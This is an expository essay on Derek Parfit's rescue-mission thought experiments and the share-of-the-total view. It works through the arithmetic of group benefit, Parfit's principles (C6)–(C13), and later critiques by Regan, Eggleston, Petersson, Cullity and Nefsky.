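# Parfit's First and Second Rescue Missions and the Share-of-the-Total View

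## The First Rescue Mission: joining a group that does not need you

The First Rescue Mission, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a thought experiment about how to count the good that one person does as a member of a group. Suppose you know all of the following. Floodwater is rising in a shaft that holds a hundred miners. A lift raised by weights on long levers can bring them up. If you and three other people stand on a platform, your combined weight will be just enough to raise the lift and save all hundred. You could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you do, a fifth person will join the other three, and the four of them will save the miners without you.

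Parfit asks which of your options would benefit people most. Going clearly would, because the hundred miners will live either way, but the other ten will live only if you go. Parfit was interested in a natural way of counting benefits that gives the opposite answer.

### The argument the case belongs to

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British moral philosopher who spent his career at All Souls College, Oxford. He studied history as an undergraduate and never took a degree in philosophy. According to Dancy's *Derek Parfit* (2020), the college grew uneasy that he had published no book, so it extended his fellowship only to 1984 and warned him that he would have to leave if he had not published one by then. The resulting book was *Reasons and Persons*, which Dancy judges made him one of the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time.

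The First Rescue Mission opens chapter 3, "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". In the previous chapter, Parfit describes situations in which each person does better by not contributing, though everyone does worse if nobody contributes, such as when fishermen overfish the sea or commuters all drive and sit in traffic. One solution is for people to care enough about one another. A common objection is that when very many people are involved, one altruistic choice makes no difference. Parfit's notes cite several writers here, including the economist Mancur Olson, whose work he calls very influential. If the objection were sound, a rational altruist would have no reason to contribute.

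Parfit thinks the share-of-the-total view is false. He sets out to correct five mistakes: (1) crediting each member of a group with a share of what the group achieves, (2) ignoring what sets of acts do together, (3) ignoring small chances, (4) ignoring small effects on very many people, and (5) ignoring imperceptible effects on very many people. He conceded in the book that the fifth might only be a special case of the second, and in an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), he withdrew the second altogether, writing that "the mistake was mine". The argument from the mine does not depend on the second.

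The share-of-the-total view is tempting because it gives an easy answer to the "no difference" objection. If a thousand people produced a benefit, each produced a thousandth of it, and a thousandth of something large is not nothing. Parfit considers this reply later in the chapter, in a case where a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will carry it to a thousand wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, perhaps too little to notice. If we count in shares, each donor has done as much good as giving one man a whole pint. Parfit agrees that every donor ought to pour, but he does not use this argument because the same way of counting leads to absurd conclusions in other cases, including that of the mine.

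### Twenty against ten

According to what Parfit calls the Share-of-the-Total View, when several people together produce a benefit, each counts as producing an equal share of it. If all five of you go to the platform, you together save a hundred lives, so your share is 100/5 = 20. That is more than the ten you would save by going elsewhere, so on this view you should join the others.

If you join the group, ten people die and no one extra is saved. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) compares the totals, which are 110 lives saved if you act independently and 100 if you join. He argues that dividing either number by the size of the group adds no moral insight.

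The error is to count twenty lives as yours when the other four people on the platform would save them anyway. If you leave, all the miners still live, and your colleagues' shares rise from 20 to 25. The ten people elsewhere have nobody else to save them, so comparing twenty with ten gives weight to miners who are safe without you at the expense of people who are not. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, describes a version of this mistake, in which you think that joining causes fifteen more lives to be saved than going off alone, when it actually causes ten fewer to be saved. Fifteen is the difference in shares with four people on the platform (25 less 10); with five, it is ten (20 less 10).

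Parfit considers five people, but the waste grows as more people join. If nine people were on the platform, and each could instead save a different group of ten, each would have a share of 100/9, or about eleven. That is more than ten, so on the Share-of-the-Total View none of them should leave. But four are enough to work the lift, and if the other five left to save the other groups, 150 people would live instead of 100.

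### Where the view came from

People had reasoned this way before Parfit named the view. Eggleston points out that Parfit's rejection of it echoes one by the philosopher Donald Regan, who compared two ways of measuring an act's consequences in a 1980 book on utilitarianism and co-operation. The "marginal" approach credits an act only with what would not have happened without it. The "contributory" approach, which Regan found in Peter Singer among others, credits everyone who takes part with an equal share of the result.

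Regan's example has the same structure as the mine case. If at least sixty of a hundred people join a project, it yields a benefit worth 110 units, and participants beyond the sixtieth add nothing. Anyone who stays out can produce one unit alone. Ninety-nine have already joined, and the hundredth, Jones, must decide whether to join. Jones would be credited with a hundredth of 110 units for joining, which is 1.1, and with only 1 for staying out. On the contributory approach, Jones should therefore join, although the project already has thirty-nine more people than it needs.

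The contributory approach responds to a real worry. When people have brought about a benefit, it seems that someone must get the credit for it. Regan thought this was a distraction for anyone deciding what to do. You list the acts open to you, work out how the world would go after each, and choose the one with the best outcome. This procedure doesn't require you to divide anything among contributors.

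Jonathan Glover also divided totals. His "principle of divisibility" concerns harms too small for anyone to detect. If it takes a hundred acts like mine to cause a detectable harm, then on this principle I have caused a hundredth of that harm. In his illustration, which Parfit quotes in an endnote, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's meal and eats it. By the second week they have scruples about taking a whole meal. They find a hundred beans in each of a hundred bowls, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Together they empty the bowls, but each goes home satisfied that he has harmed nobody, because no villager could taste the loss of one bean. Parfit calls the example brilliant and says that his own chapter derives from it.

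One can consistently praise Glover's fractions and reject those on the platform, because with the beans an equal share of the total is the same as the difference one person makes. The hundred bandits eat ten thousand beans between them, so an equal share is a hundred, and if one bandit stayed away, a hundred beans would stay in the bowls. Parfit gives the general reason in his 1988 draft. Where every act has the same effect however many other people act, the marginal effect of one act equals the average. Where there is a threshold, the two can differ. The lift has a threshold at four, so the fourth person to step on the platform makes a difference of a hundred lives, and a fifth makes none. The average over five people is twenty lives, but nobody's stepping on or off changes the number saved by twenty.

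### Subtracting what the others lose

Parfit himself suggests how a defender of the share-of-the-total view could try to repair it. On the revised view, the good you do by joining is your share minus any reduction that your joining causes in the shares of others. With five people on the platform, your share is 20 lives. Without you, the other four would have had shares of 25 each. Your joining reduces each of their shares by 5, or 20 in total, so the good you do is 20 − 20 = 0. The revised view therefore correctly implies that you should go and save the ten.

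Parfit specifies what the fifth person does if you leave. He is less definite about what that person does if you stay, but in his sums he assumes that all five turn up. Suppose instead that the fifth person stays away once you have joined. Four people are then on the platform, and your share is 25. Your three companions have 25 each whether you or the fifth person takes the fourth place, so they lose nothing. The fifth person would have had 25 and now has none. Your score is 25 − 25, which is again zero.

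The cancelling occurs whatever the numbers are. Suppose *n* people would save the hundred without you, and you join them anyway.

- Your share is 100/(*n* + 1).
- Each of the others drops from 100/*n* to 100/(*n* + 1), a loss of 100/(*n*(*n* + 1)).
- There are *n* of them, so together they lose 100/(*n* + 1), which is exactly your share.

On the revised view, anyone who joins a group that would have done just as well without them counts as producing no benefit, however large the group. Each person in the crowd of nine therefore has a reason to leave until only four remain.

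### If the fifth person might not come

In Parfit's case, the lift needs four people and gains nothing from a fifth. The other three will come whatever you do, and only you can reach the ten. He mentions no promise to the team and no danger on the platform. He asks only which act would benefit people most, and leaves open what else might bear on what you ought to do. You need not be a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their outcomes, to care about the answer. Parfit thinks every plausible moral theory will sometimes tell us to choose the act that benefits people most.

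Most importantly, you know that the fifth person will step in. If you didn't know this, the verdict could be the opposite. Later in the chapter, Parfit recommends that when effects are uncertain, we choose the act with the greatest expected benefit, which is calculated by multiplying each possible benefit by the chance that the act will produce it. The calculation that follows applies his method to the miners, which he does not do himself.

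Let *p* be the probability that the fifth person takes your place. If you stay, a hundred people live. If you leave, the ten live for certain and the hundred live with probability *p*, so the expected number saved is 10 + 100*p*. Leaving is better only if

10 + 100*p* > 100, that is, if *p* > 0.9.

If there is a 95 per cent chance that the fifth person will come to replace you, leaving saves 105 lives in expectation, compared with 100 if you stay, so you should go. At 80 per cent, leaving saves only 90, so you should stay even though the fifth person will probably come. The chance must be above 90 per cent because leaving saves ten more lives if a replacement comes but ninety fewer if none does. The more people you could save elsewhere, the lower this threshold is. It is 50 per cent if you could save fifty people and 99 per cent if you could save only one.

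Suppose you are 80 per cent sure, you stay, and it turns out that the fifth person was on the way. Ten people have died whom you could have saved. A distinction in the 1988 draft helps to settle whether you acted wrongly. Parfit calls an act objectively right if it would be what you ought to do if you knew all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what you ought to do given what you have reason to believe. In his example, which involves another flooded mine, ten men are in one of two shafts, with equal probability, and you must choose a floodgate to close before you can find out which. Two of the gates each protect a different shaft, and closing one saves all ten men if they are in that shaft and none if they are in the other. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. You ought to close the third gate, although you can be certain that you would choose a different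 one if you knew where the men were. Staying on the platform at 80 per cent is likewise subjectively right, whatever the fifth person was going to do. In the First Rescue Mission itself you know everything relevant, so the two kinds of rightness coincide, and the mistake in going by shares cannot be blamed on bad information.

Someone who follows the Share-of-the-Total View compares 20 with 10 and joins the rescue, whatever the probability *p* that a replacement would step in. Joining is the right choice whenever *p* is below 0.9, but if the replacement is certain, it saves ten fewer lives than the alternative. In ordinary life, people can rarely be sure that someone else will take over a job or make up a missing donation, which may be part of why the view seems sensible there.

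### What survives

In the mine case, the Share-of-the-Total View fails as a rule for deciding what to do. The case gives no reason to object to using the same arithmetic to divide praise, reward or responsibility for what people have done. If the mine's owners put up a reward of £100 for the five people on the platform, it would be reasonable to give each of them £20, since all five stood in the same place and did the same thing. A person might even be due a fifth of the thanks for a rescue that he or she ought not to have joined. Chappell likewise limits the objection to what happens when this kind of accounting guides our decisions.

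The case also does not settle whether taking part counts for something in itself. Cullity (2023) describes the familiar idea that it does, and that we have a reason to join in because other people are doing something worthwhile together. Taking part would have to count for a great deal to outweigh saving ten lives.

The First Rescue Mission does not refute the revised view as a decision rule either. The view works in the mine because nobody else's share goes up when a superfluous person steps onto the platform, so subtracting what the others lose counts everything that your arrival does to them. Parfit's own replacement, (C6), does without shares and compares only how much people would benefit after each act. To find a case where the two disagree, he needed a rescuer whose arrival makes other people's efforts succeed, because the revised view deducts what you take from your colleagues' shares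 but gives no credit for what you add.

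## The Second Rescue Mission: a group that needs every member

In Parfit's Second Rescue Mission, a hundred people are again in danger, and you and three others can again save them by working together. This time no fifth person is available, so if any of you stays away, all hundred will die. You could instead go elsewhere and save fifty other people on your own.

Parfit assumes that the other three will take part. A hundred people will then live if you join them, and fifty if you don't, so you ought to join. The share-of-the-total view implies the opposite, because your share of the hundred lives is 25, which is less than fifty. The revised view gives the same wrong answer. The others would save nobody without you, so your joining doesn't reduce their shares, and nothing is subtracted from your 25.

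The Share-of-the-Total View overvalues a rescuer's contribution in the mine case, where the rescuer isn't needed, and undervalues it here, where the mission fails if any member is missing. No fixed discount or bonus for working in a group could correct both errors.

### Adding what the others gain

Parfit therefore makes a second revision, which adds to your own share any increase you cause in the shares of others. If you join, your share is 25. Your three colleagues also get 25 each, and they would have had nothing without you, so you raise their shares by a total of 75. Your score is 25 + 75 = 100, and you should join.

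The same calculation gives each of the other three a score of 100. Parfit concludes that the doubly revised view is not a version of the Share-of-the-Total View, because it credits each rescuer with the whole benefit. In an endnote, he says he owes these points to a comment by the philosopher Martin Hollis.

Parfit gives only the numbers for this case, but algebra shows why the shares cancel out. Suppose you and *n* others would together save *W* people, and the others would save *V* people without you.

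- Your share is *W*/(*n* + 1).
- The others' shares add up to *nW*/(*n* + 1) if you join and to *V* if you don't, so you change them by *nW*/(*n* + 1) − *V*.
- Your share plus that change is *W* − *V*.

The result is the number of people the group saves because you are in it. It would be the same if the rescuers divided the credit unequally, for example by hours worked, because any credit you lost would go to the others.

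The formula also covers groups that could save some people without you. If three others would save 60 people without you and 100 with you, your score for joining is 40. The revised view would give you only 25, and would wrongly imply that you should save 30 people elsewhere instead.

### (C6) and the meaning of "benefit"

Parfit then restates the doubly revised view without referring to shares. According to (C6), you benefit people most by choosing the act that leads to their receiving the greatest benefit. This is not circular, because "the greatest benefit" refers to what people receive, however many others help to provide it. To compare two acts, you add up all the benefits people would receive after each, subtract the losses, and see which total is greater.

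The four ways of counting give these results, with the better option on each in bold:

| | First mission: join | First mission: go elsewhere | Second mission: join | Second mission: go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-of-the-Total View | **20** | 10 | 25 | **50** |
| Revised view | 0 | **10** | 25 | **50** |
| Doubly revised view | 0 | **10** | **100** | 50 |
| (C6), total lives saved | 100 | **110** | **100** | 50 |

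(C6) changes what it means to benefit someone in two ways. When you say that you benefited a person, people ordinarily take you to mean that your act was the main or immediate cause of the benefit. On (C6), a remote cause is enough if the person would not otherwise have received the benefit. If a mechanic repairs an ambulance and it reaches a patient who would have died waiting for another one, the mechanic benefits the patient as much as the doctor does.

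The second change narrows what counts as benefiting someone. Suppose you can save either J's life or K's arm. If you don't save J, someone else certainly will, but nobody else can save K's arm. In the ordinary sense, you would do more for J by saving his life than for K by saving his arm. On (C6), you would not benefit J, because he will live whatever you do. Your act would be sufficient to save him but not necessary. Parfit concludes that you should save K's arm.

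It would be strange to tell J, just after pulling him out of a river, that you had not benefited him. Parfit accepts that he is revising the ordinary use of "benefit", but his advice doesn't depend on the revision. He could have kept the usual meaning and said that we should sometimes pass up the act that benefits people most. But he could not have kept the usual meaning and also advised us to benefit people as much as possible, because if we followed that advice, K would lose an arm and J would be no better off.

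### Credits that add up to four hundred

If each of the four rescuers counts as saving a hundred lives, their credits add up to 400 lives, though only a hundred people were in danger. Parfit denies that this is an objection. He replies that each rescuer does save a hundred lives, "not by himself, but with the help of the others".

The reply works because each figure comes from a separate comparison. Yours compares what happens with what would have happened if you alone had stayed away, and each colleague's does the same for that colleague. The same hundred people die in all four alternatives, so adding the figures counts every survivor four times. You don't need the sum to decide whether to join, only the comparison between the hundred people saved if you join and the fifty you could save elsewhere.

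*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a blog post defending Parfit, gives a more everyday example. You win a debate because two of the three judges vote for you. You would have lost if either of those judges had voted the other way, or if you had not taken part. Three people each made the difference, but there was only one win. The differences individuals make can also add up to less than the total. When five people stand on the platform in the mine, a hundred miners live, but each of the five makes a difference of zero.

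Some purposes, such as dividing a reward, require figures that add up to the total. An organiser who added up what each rescuer reported would credit the mission with 400 lives and badly overrate it. The organiser should compare what the four would achieve together on the mission with what they would achieve if all of them did something else.

### When all four could save fifty alone

In Parfit's case, only you have something else to do. Suppose instead that each of the four could save a different group of fifty people single-handedly. If all four go on the mission, they save a hundred. If they all go their separate ways, they save two hundred. The best choice for any one of them depends on what the other three do:

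| How many of the other three join | Lives saved if you join | Lives saved if you leave |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 100 | 50 |
| Two | 50 | 100 |
| One | 100 | 150 |
| None | 150 | 200 |

On (C6), you should join if all three of the others do, and otherwise leave. So if everybody joins, everybody has acted as (C6) recommends. This pattern is stable, in the sense that nobody could improve the result by changing only their own choice. But it saves half as many people as the other stable pattern, in which everybody leaves. Each rescuer can truthfully say that fifty more people are alive because he or she joined, even though a hundred more would be alive if all four had left.

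Bentham's Bulldog raises this variant as a possible objection and argues that it "dissolves" once we think carefully about what would otherwise have happened. The post suggests that if you don't join, the others presumably won't either, so your leaving leads to 200 lives saved instead of 100. If the others are going to leave anyway, your leaving is still better, because it saves 200 rather than 150. You should join only if the others will join whatever you do, in which case, according to the post, you raise the number saved from 100 to 200.

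The last pair of figures is wrong. If the other three join regardless, a hundred people live if you join and fifty if you leave. The advice to join is still correct, but the mistake hides the difficulty. The post's figure of two hundred is the number the four would save if they all left, so it makes the worse stable pattern, in which all four join, look as good as the better one, in which all four leave.

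If the others can see you go, it is reasonable to suggest that they would follow you, because they would know that the mission had failed and would set off to save their own groups of fifty. This is not reasonable if the four must choose at the same time, without contact. Regan had already examined this kind of reasoning in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). In his example, two people called Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence the other. The outcome is worth ten units if both push, six if neither does, and zero if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, but they end up with six units instead of ten.

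Regan objects to the argument that Whiff should push because Poof always does whatever is best in the circumstances and so will push if Whiff does. He says it confuses the assumption that Poof does in fact act for the best, given what Whiff does, with the assumption that Poof would have acted for the best whatever Whiff had done. The second assumption is much stronger and seems to amount to saying that Whiff's choice causes Poof's. If it held for both of them, each choice would have to cause the other.

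Bentham's Bulldog does show that (C6) never gives bad advice to one person, taking as given how the others would respond. The variant raises a different problem: four people can all follow good individual advice and still do badly together.

The variant is also awkward for Parfit because the Share-of-the-Total View does well in it. Each person's share of the mission is 25 lives, which is less than 50, so four people who went by shares would all leave and save 200. An equal share is the group's total divided by its size, so when all four have the same alternative, comparing shares gives the same answer as comparing the totals if all join and if all leave. The view goes wrong when the others' choices don't match yours. If three people have already committed to the mission, someone who goes by shares will still leave, and 50 fewer lives will be saved.

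Suppose you don't know what the others will do. Joining saves fifty more lives than leaving if the other three all join, and fifty fewer if any of them doesn't. You should join only if the chance that all three will come is above one half. If they decide independently, each must be at least about 79 per cent likely to come, because 0.79 cubed is about one half. Four people with no idea what to expect would probably all leave, which is the best result, while members of a crew that always turns out when the alarm sounds would all join.

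### Choosing as a member of a group

Parfit responds to coordination problems with a further principle, (C9). Even if your act had the best consequences of those open to you, it may not be what you ought to have done. You should also have asked whether you belonged to a group that could have produced a better outcome by acting differently. If you could have persuaded the group to do so, you ought to have persuaded it. So if one of the four rescuers has a radio, and the others would listen, that person ought to call off the mission.

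(C9) adds less than it seems to, because if you could have persuaded the others, persuading them was one of the acts open to you, and (C6) already favours it over quietly joining. (C9) is a useful reminder to consider options besides joining and leaving, but it doesn't help four people who cannot communicate. Parfit grants that (C9) does not always yield the right answer by itself, and refers readers to Regan for the harder cases. He later withdrew the second of his five mistakes, under which he had placed (C9), but the problem of Whiff and Poof doesn't depend on that part of his chapter.

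Regan wanted a moral theory with a property that he calls adaptability. However many people follow the theory, they should together produce the best results possible for them as a group, given how everyone else behaves. (C6) lacks this property, since all four rescuers can follow it and save only a hundred. In Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, each person takes five steps:

1. Be ready to take part in a joint effort to bring about the best outcome.
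2. Work out who else is willing and well enough informed to take part.
3. Find out what everyone else is doing, or would do in response.
4. Identify the best plan for the co-operators, given what the others do.
5. Carry out your own part of that plan.

In the variant, what people should do under the theory depends on how many of them are co-operators. If all four are, they should all leave, and they save 200 people. If one person is sure to join, the other three should still leave, and they save 150. If two are sure to join, the remaining two save 100 whether they both join or both leave, but only 50 if they split up. If you are the only co-operator and the other three are sure to join, you should join them, as in Parfit's original case.

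Regan also proves that no theory can be adaptable if it only tells people which acts to perform. When all four rescuers join, each act is the right response to the other three, so we cannot criticise any one act. The rescuers lacked a shared readiness to look for the best joint plan. Co-operative utilitarianism therefore requires certain attitudes and beliefs as well as certain acts.

Co-operation is demanding because you must know that the others are willing, that they know you are, that they know you know this, and so on, potentially without end. Regan answers that people can co-operate if they have only the first few of these beliefs, as long as none of them has a false belief further up the series. Four strangers who cannot talk to one another may not have even those first few.

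In *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, Portmore (2013) looks for a position between two extremes. At one extreme, you treat other people's choices as something you can predict but not control, like the path of a hurricane. Four people who think this way may all join because each expects the others to. At the other extreme, you always count on others to do their part in the best possible plan. You would then leave, as that plan requires, even if the other three were certain to join, and fifty people would live instead of a hundred. Portmore argues that you should count on others only when you can ensure that they will do their part, for instance by having the right attitudes yourself. On his view, you should leave if your intending to leave would lead the other three to leave as well, but you should go with them if they have already set off and nothing you do will bring them back.

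## The Third Rescue Mission: when no single rescuer makes a difference

In the Third Rescue Mission, a hundred miners are again trapped in a flooded mine. Four people standing on the platform are enough to raise the lift, but five stand on it, and all the miners are saved. If any one of the five had stayed at home, the other four would still have saved everyone, so (C6) implies that each of the five has benefited nobody, even though the miners would have died if none of the five had come.

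Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when people do more than is needed to produce it, so that no single act makes a difference. Having more rescuers than needed on the platform does no harm. Parfit reaches this case after discussing killings, where overdetermination is more disturbing.

### Two bullets

X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Given that the other person shoots, neither shot makes a difference to whether he dies, so on (C6) neither X nor Y harms him. Anyone who thinks that an act can be wrong only because of its own effects must then conclude that neither acted wrongly, which Parfit calls absurd. Parfit keeps (C6), which some people would blame for this conclusion, and adds (C7). On (C7), an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, and an act that benefits nobody can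 still be what someone ought to do if it belongs to a set of acts that together do good.

X and Y together kill the man, because he would have lived if neither had shot. The five rescuers together save the miners. To apply (C7) more widely, we need to know which acts belong to the set.

### Who belongs to the group

The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Parfit doesn't want to count Astaire among those who harmed him. He therefore proposes in (C8) that when a group together harms or benefits people, it is the smallest group whose members could have prevented that harm or benefit by all acting differently. In the shooting, that group is X and Y.

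(C8) also gives different results in two poisoning cases. In the first, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. The man would have lived only if both had acted differently, so both belong to the group. In the second, Y can save a stranger's life by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man at once, and Y does it because the man is about to die anyway. Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him. X alone is therefore the smallest "group", and Parfit concludes that Y acted rightly.

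(C8) fails in the platform case. Parfit notes that there is no single smallest group but does not count the candidates. If one of the five leaves, four remain and the lift still rises. If two leave, it doesn't. Any two of the five therefore form a smallest group, which makes ten pairs, and no pair has a better claim than the others to be the group that saved the miners. The full group of five does not qualify because it is larger than these pairs.

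Parfit does not apply (C8) to the Second Rescue Mission, where it gives a stranger result. That mission fails if any one of its four members stays away, so under (C8) each rescuer alone is a smallest group. The four rescuers therefore count as four separate groups of one, even though they could save the hundred only by working together.

If *n* people take part in a task that needs *k* of them, the smallest groups whose withdrawal would make it fail have *n* − *k* + 1 members. With nine people on the platform and four needed, each such group has six members, and there are 84 of them. The groups get bigger as more unneeded people turn up. (C8) measures how many people would have to drop out before the rescue failed, which is a poor guide to who carried it out.

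Wieland (2021), in *Participation and Degrees*, mentions a different test, on which a person belongs to the group if he or she is a necessary member of some set of people sufficient to do the job. Any four of the five rescuers are sufficient, but no three are, so all five belong. The test also puts all four members of the Second Mission into one group. But Y's act was sufficient by itself to kill the man, so the test brings Y back into the second poisoning, which Parfit designed (C8) to prevent.

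### One pint too many

Parfit returns to surplus helpers with the water-cart bound for the wounded men. Suppose the cart holds a thousand pints and is already full when you arrive with another pint. If you pour yours in, a pint will run down a drain, so you have no reason to pour. But if you did pour, you would be in the same position as everyone else who had poured. If any one of the others had stayed away, your pint would have filled the gap, and the men would have drunk just as much. This means we can't explain why you have no reason to pour by saying that you would not be one of the people who help the men.

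The difference is what each person knew. The other donors had no reason to expect you, so each had good reason to think that the men would get most if everybody poured, whereas you could see that the cart was full. Under Parfit's principle for such cases, (C13), you have no moral reason to join a group if you believe that it is already too large or would be if you joined. A group is too large if one or more of its members could have stayed away without reducing the benefit.

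The same reasoning applies to the five on the platform. If the fifth could see four already in place, the fifth had no reason to join them. If all five ran to the mine in the dark, each believing that only three others were coming, each did what they ought to have done.

Real rescuers would usually be somewhere in between. Suppose you think each of the other four has an independent 90 per cent chance of turning up. Your weight matters only if exactly three of them come, which has a probability of 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 29 per cent. Going to the platform therefore saves about 29 lives in expectation, more than the ten you could save elsewhere in the First Rescue Mission. If each has a 99 per cent chance of coming, the probability that you are needed falls to about 4 per cent, so you should save the ten instead. We can decide both cases by expected benefit, without using (C7) or (C13).

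(C13) runs into trouble when everybody knows that everybody is coming. Michael Otsuka raised this problem in 1991, and Cullity discusses it in *Pooled Beneficence* (2000). If the group could spare any one contributor, every contributor, not just the latecomer, should believe that the group is too large. So if five rescuers are each sure of the other four, (C13) implies that none of them has a moral reason to be there. If they can see one another, one can step down, and the remaining four are then all needed. If they must decide at the same moment, (C13) applies equally to all five, and if they all stay away because of it, a hundred people die. Rescuers who foresaw this would no longer be sure that the others would come, which turns the case into a coordination problem.

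The objection is harder to answer in the water-cart case, at least for people who think that a benefit too small to notice is no benefit. If you remove one pint from a thousand, none of the wounded men can tell. For them, a thousand donors are therefore too many, and so are 999, and so on down until the men are drinking so little that they would notice a missing pint. Parfit believes that there are imperceptible benefits, so he can say that every pint does some good until the cart is full. But he wanted an argument that would also convince people who deny this, and (C13) gives those people a reason to keep their water.

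### Does taking part matter?

Eggleston argues that Parfit's chapter gives conflicting answers about whether participation matters. By participation he means being one of the people who together produce an outcome, even if one's own act is redundant. On Eggleston's reading, Parfit rejects the Share-of-the-Total View because it implies that you have a moral reason to join a rescue that doesn't need you, and this rejection suggests that participation doesn't matter. But according to (C7), X acts wrongly by joining Y in a killing that Y would have carried out anyway, which suggests that participation does matter.

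Eggleston allows that participation may be one consideration among several, so it can matter without being decisive. He finds some support in American tort law for the view that it matters. When either of two causes would have been enough to bring about an indivisible injury such as a death, courts hold each party liable for all of it, whereas someone counting in shares would assign each party half. Eggleston grants that liability is only a rough guide to blame.

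Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, denies that there is a contradiction. Someone could think that joining a rescue is worth something without thinking that it is worth an equal share of the lives saved, or that it outweighs saving ten. That person could reject the Share-of-the-Total View and still accept (C7).

This is correct, but it makes the First Rescue Mission a weak test, because the case shows only that taking part is worth less than ten lives. A better test leaves out the ten. Suppose four people are on the platform, and you are standing beside it with nothing else to do. (C13) implies that you have no reason at all to step up. So Parfit is committed to more than the modest view that Petersson shows to be consistent.

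(C13) removes the inconsistency for rescues. Under (C7), belonging to a group that does good *can* make an act obligatory, and (C13) rules this out when you know that the group has enough people. Together they imply that you should leave the mine and keep your pint. But the half of (C7) about benefits then matters little in rescues, because people who know they are surplus have no reason to join, and people who are unsure can decide by expected benefit.

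There is also no version of (C13) for harm. If there were, each gunman could plead that he knew the other would shoot, so the group of killers was already large enough without him. Parfit wants to condemn both gunmen. Knowing that you are not needed therefore removes your reason to help but not your reason to avoid harming, and Parfit does not explain the difference.

Eggleston also considers avoiding the problem by choosing the set of acts more carefully. If the relevant set consists of four people standing on the platform while you save the ten, (C7) does not imply that you should go to the mine. He answers that on this reading (C7) no longer implies that participation matters, so anyone who joined the surplus rescue on the grounds that participation matters would still be making a mistake.

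### What puts an act in the set

Petersson also argues that even (C7) need not give any weight to *mere* participation. X's bullet starts a process that will kill the man unless the other bullet does so. This is a fact about what the shot does, although the shot makes no difference to whether the man dies. Petersson calls it a causal tendency, and argues that this tendency makes each shot wrong and that X's being part of a group is irrelevant.

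One of Petersson's examples is the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland. Perhaps the cod would have disappeared just as fast if any one of the fishermen had not fished. If we still want to blame him, we have to point to something he did to the fish, since the people who overfished need not have belonged to a union or had anything else in common. Petersson also imagines a man who eats bad salmon and then has an unrelated brain haemorrhage, which kills him at exactly the moment the poisoning would have. Neither event made a difference to his death, but both were bad for him, and it would be odd to say that the haemorrhage participated in something.

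Petersson also questions what it means to say that a set of acts "together" harms someone. If X and Y had not both fired, perhaps one of them still would have, and the man would still have died. Parfit compares the shooting with a case in which neither fires, and Petersson thinks that choice is arbitrary at best. The same problem arises with the platform. If not all five had stood there, the most similar alternative is that four did and the miners still lived, so by that comparison even the five together save nobody.

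Causal tendencies explain the bullet case better than the lift case, because each shot was deadly by itself, but one rescuer's weight alone would not have raised anybody. Petersson could reply that each rescuer's weight pressed on the levers and was part of what raised the lift. But if pressing on the levers counts in favour of an act, then the idle bystander has some reason to climb onto a full platform, and (C13) is false.

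### Jackson's objection

Frank Jackson argued in 1997 that (C7) does not belong in consequentialism. As Petersson reports the argument, if X holds fire, Y kills the man alone, and if X shoots, they kill him together. X's choice changes only who does the killing. A consequentialist who cares about that accepts a value that differs from person to person, but consequentialism is supposed to rank outcomes from no one's point of view.

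Eggleston replies that who does the killing can be relevant to judging someone's conduct without being relevant to which outcome is better. He borrows a case from Jackson, in which you can either kill one of a person's parents or let that person kill both. Your conduct is better if you kill the one. Petersson is rightly unpersuaded, because killing the one is better only because one person dies instead of two. He has more sympathy with Eggleston's further reply that consequentialists can judge an act by the consequences of the set of acts it belongs to. But he thinks they would want some connection between the act and the bad result, which his appeal to causal tendencies is meant to provide.

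Jackson also pointed out that a real gunman could not be certain that his shot would be unnecessary. X's shot might then make the difference, and a consequentialist can condemn it for that risk. This answer covers most actual killings, but not the stipulated case, in which X knows that Y will not miss. In that case, a consequentialist who judges acts one at a time has to accept that X's shot makes nothing worse. Parfit proposed (C7) to correct the second of his five mistakes, but later withdrew it.

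### Fairness and influence

Later writers have tried to say more exactly when there is a reason to join in. Cullity discusses a rescue party of a fixed size, in which someone else will take your place if you refuse. He holds that if you join, you benefit the people you rescue, even though it makes no difference to them whether you or your substitute comes. He is using "benefit" in its ordinary sense, which Parfit gave up when he adopted (C6).

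Cullity bases the reason to contribute on fairness. If we ought to help as a group and others are doing the work, it is unfair to rely on them while excusing yourself. But when the water-cart is already full, you can keep your pint without taking advantage of anyone, because you rely on other people's willingness to fill the cart and nobody relies on anyone's willingness to make it overflow. In *Participatory Moral Reasons*, Cullity (2023) treats a lifeboat that already has enough rescuers in a similar way. If extra people would only waste effort that could do more good elsewhere, the larger group's action is not worthwhile, and fairness gives no reason to join it. Otsuka's problem does not arise, because Cullity asks whether the group has reason to grow, not whether it could spare each member in turn.

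In 2020, Jan Willem Wieland and van Oeveren proposed that taking part is itself a reason to act, with no appeal to fairness. On their view, as Nefsky describes it in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), you have a reason to do something if by doing it you would participate in a group that benefits others. You participate if your act adds to a quantity that produces the benefit because enough other people also add to it. On the platform, the quantity is weight. All five rescuers add weight, so all five count as participants, and it no longer matters that there are ten smallest groups. But a sixth or a sixtieth person would add weight too, and so would also count as a participant.

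Nefsky's paper appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Practical Ethics* as Cullity's. In one of her counterexamples, three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One walker has a ten-dollar bill, another has a five, and the third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter does not buy a fourth. Because the quarter adds to the money in the machine, Wieland and van Oeveren must say there is a moral reason to put it in, which Nefsky finds implausible.

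In another case, two villains open the locks on a canal to drown a man who cannot swim, and you get into the water to save him. Your body raises its level by an imperceptible and harmless amount. On the same account, you are participating in the drowning, which is some reason not to go in.

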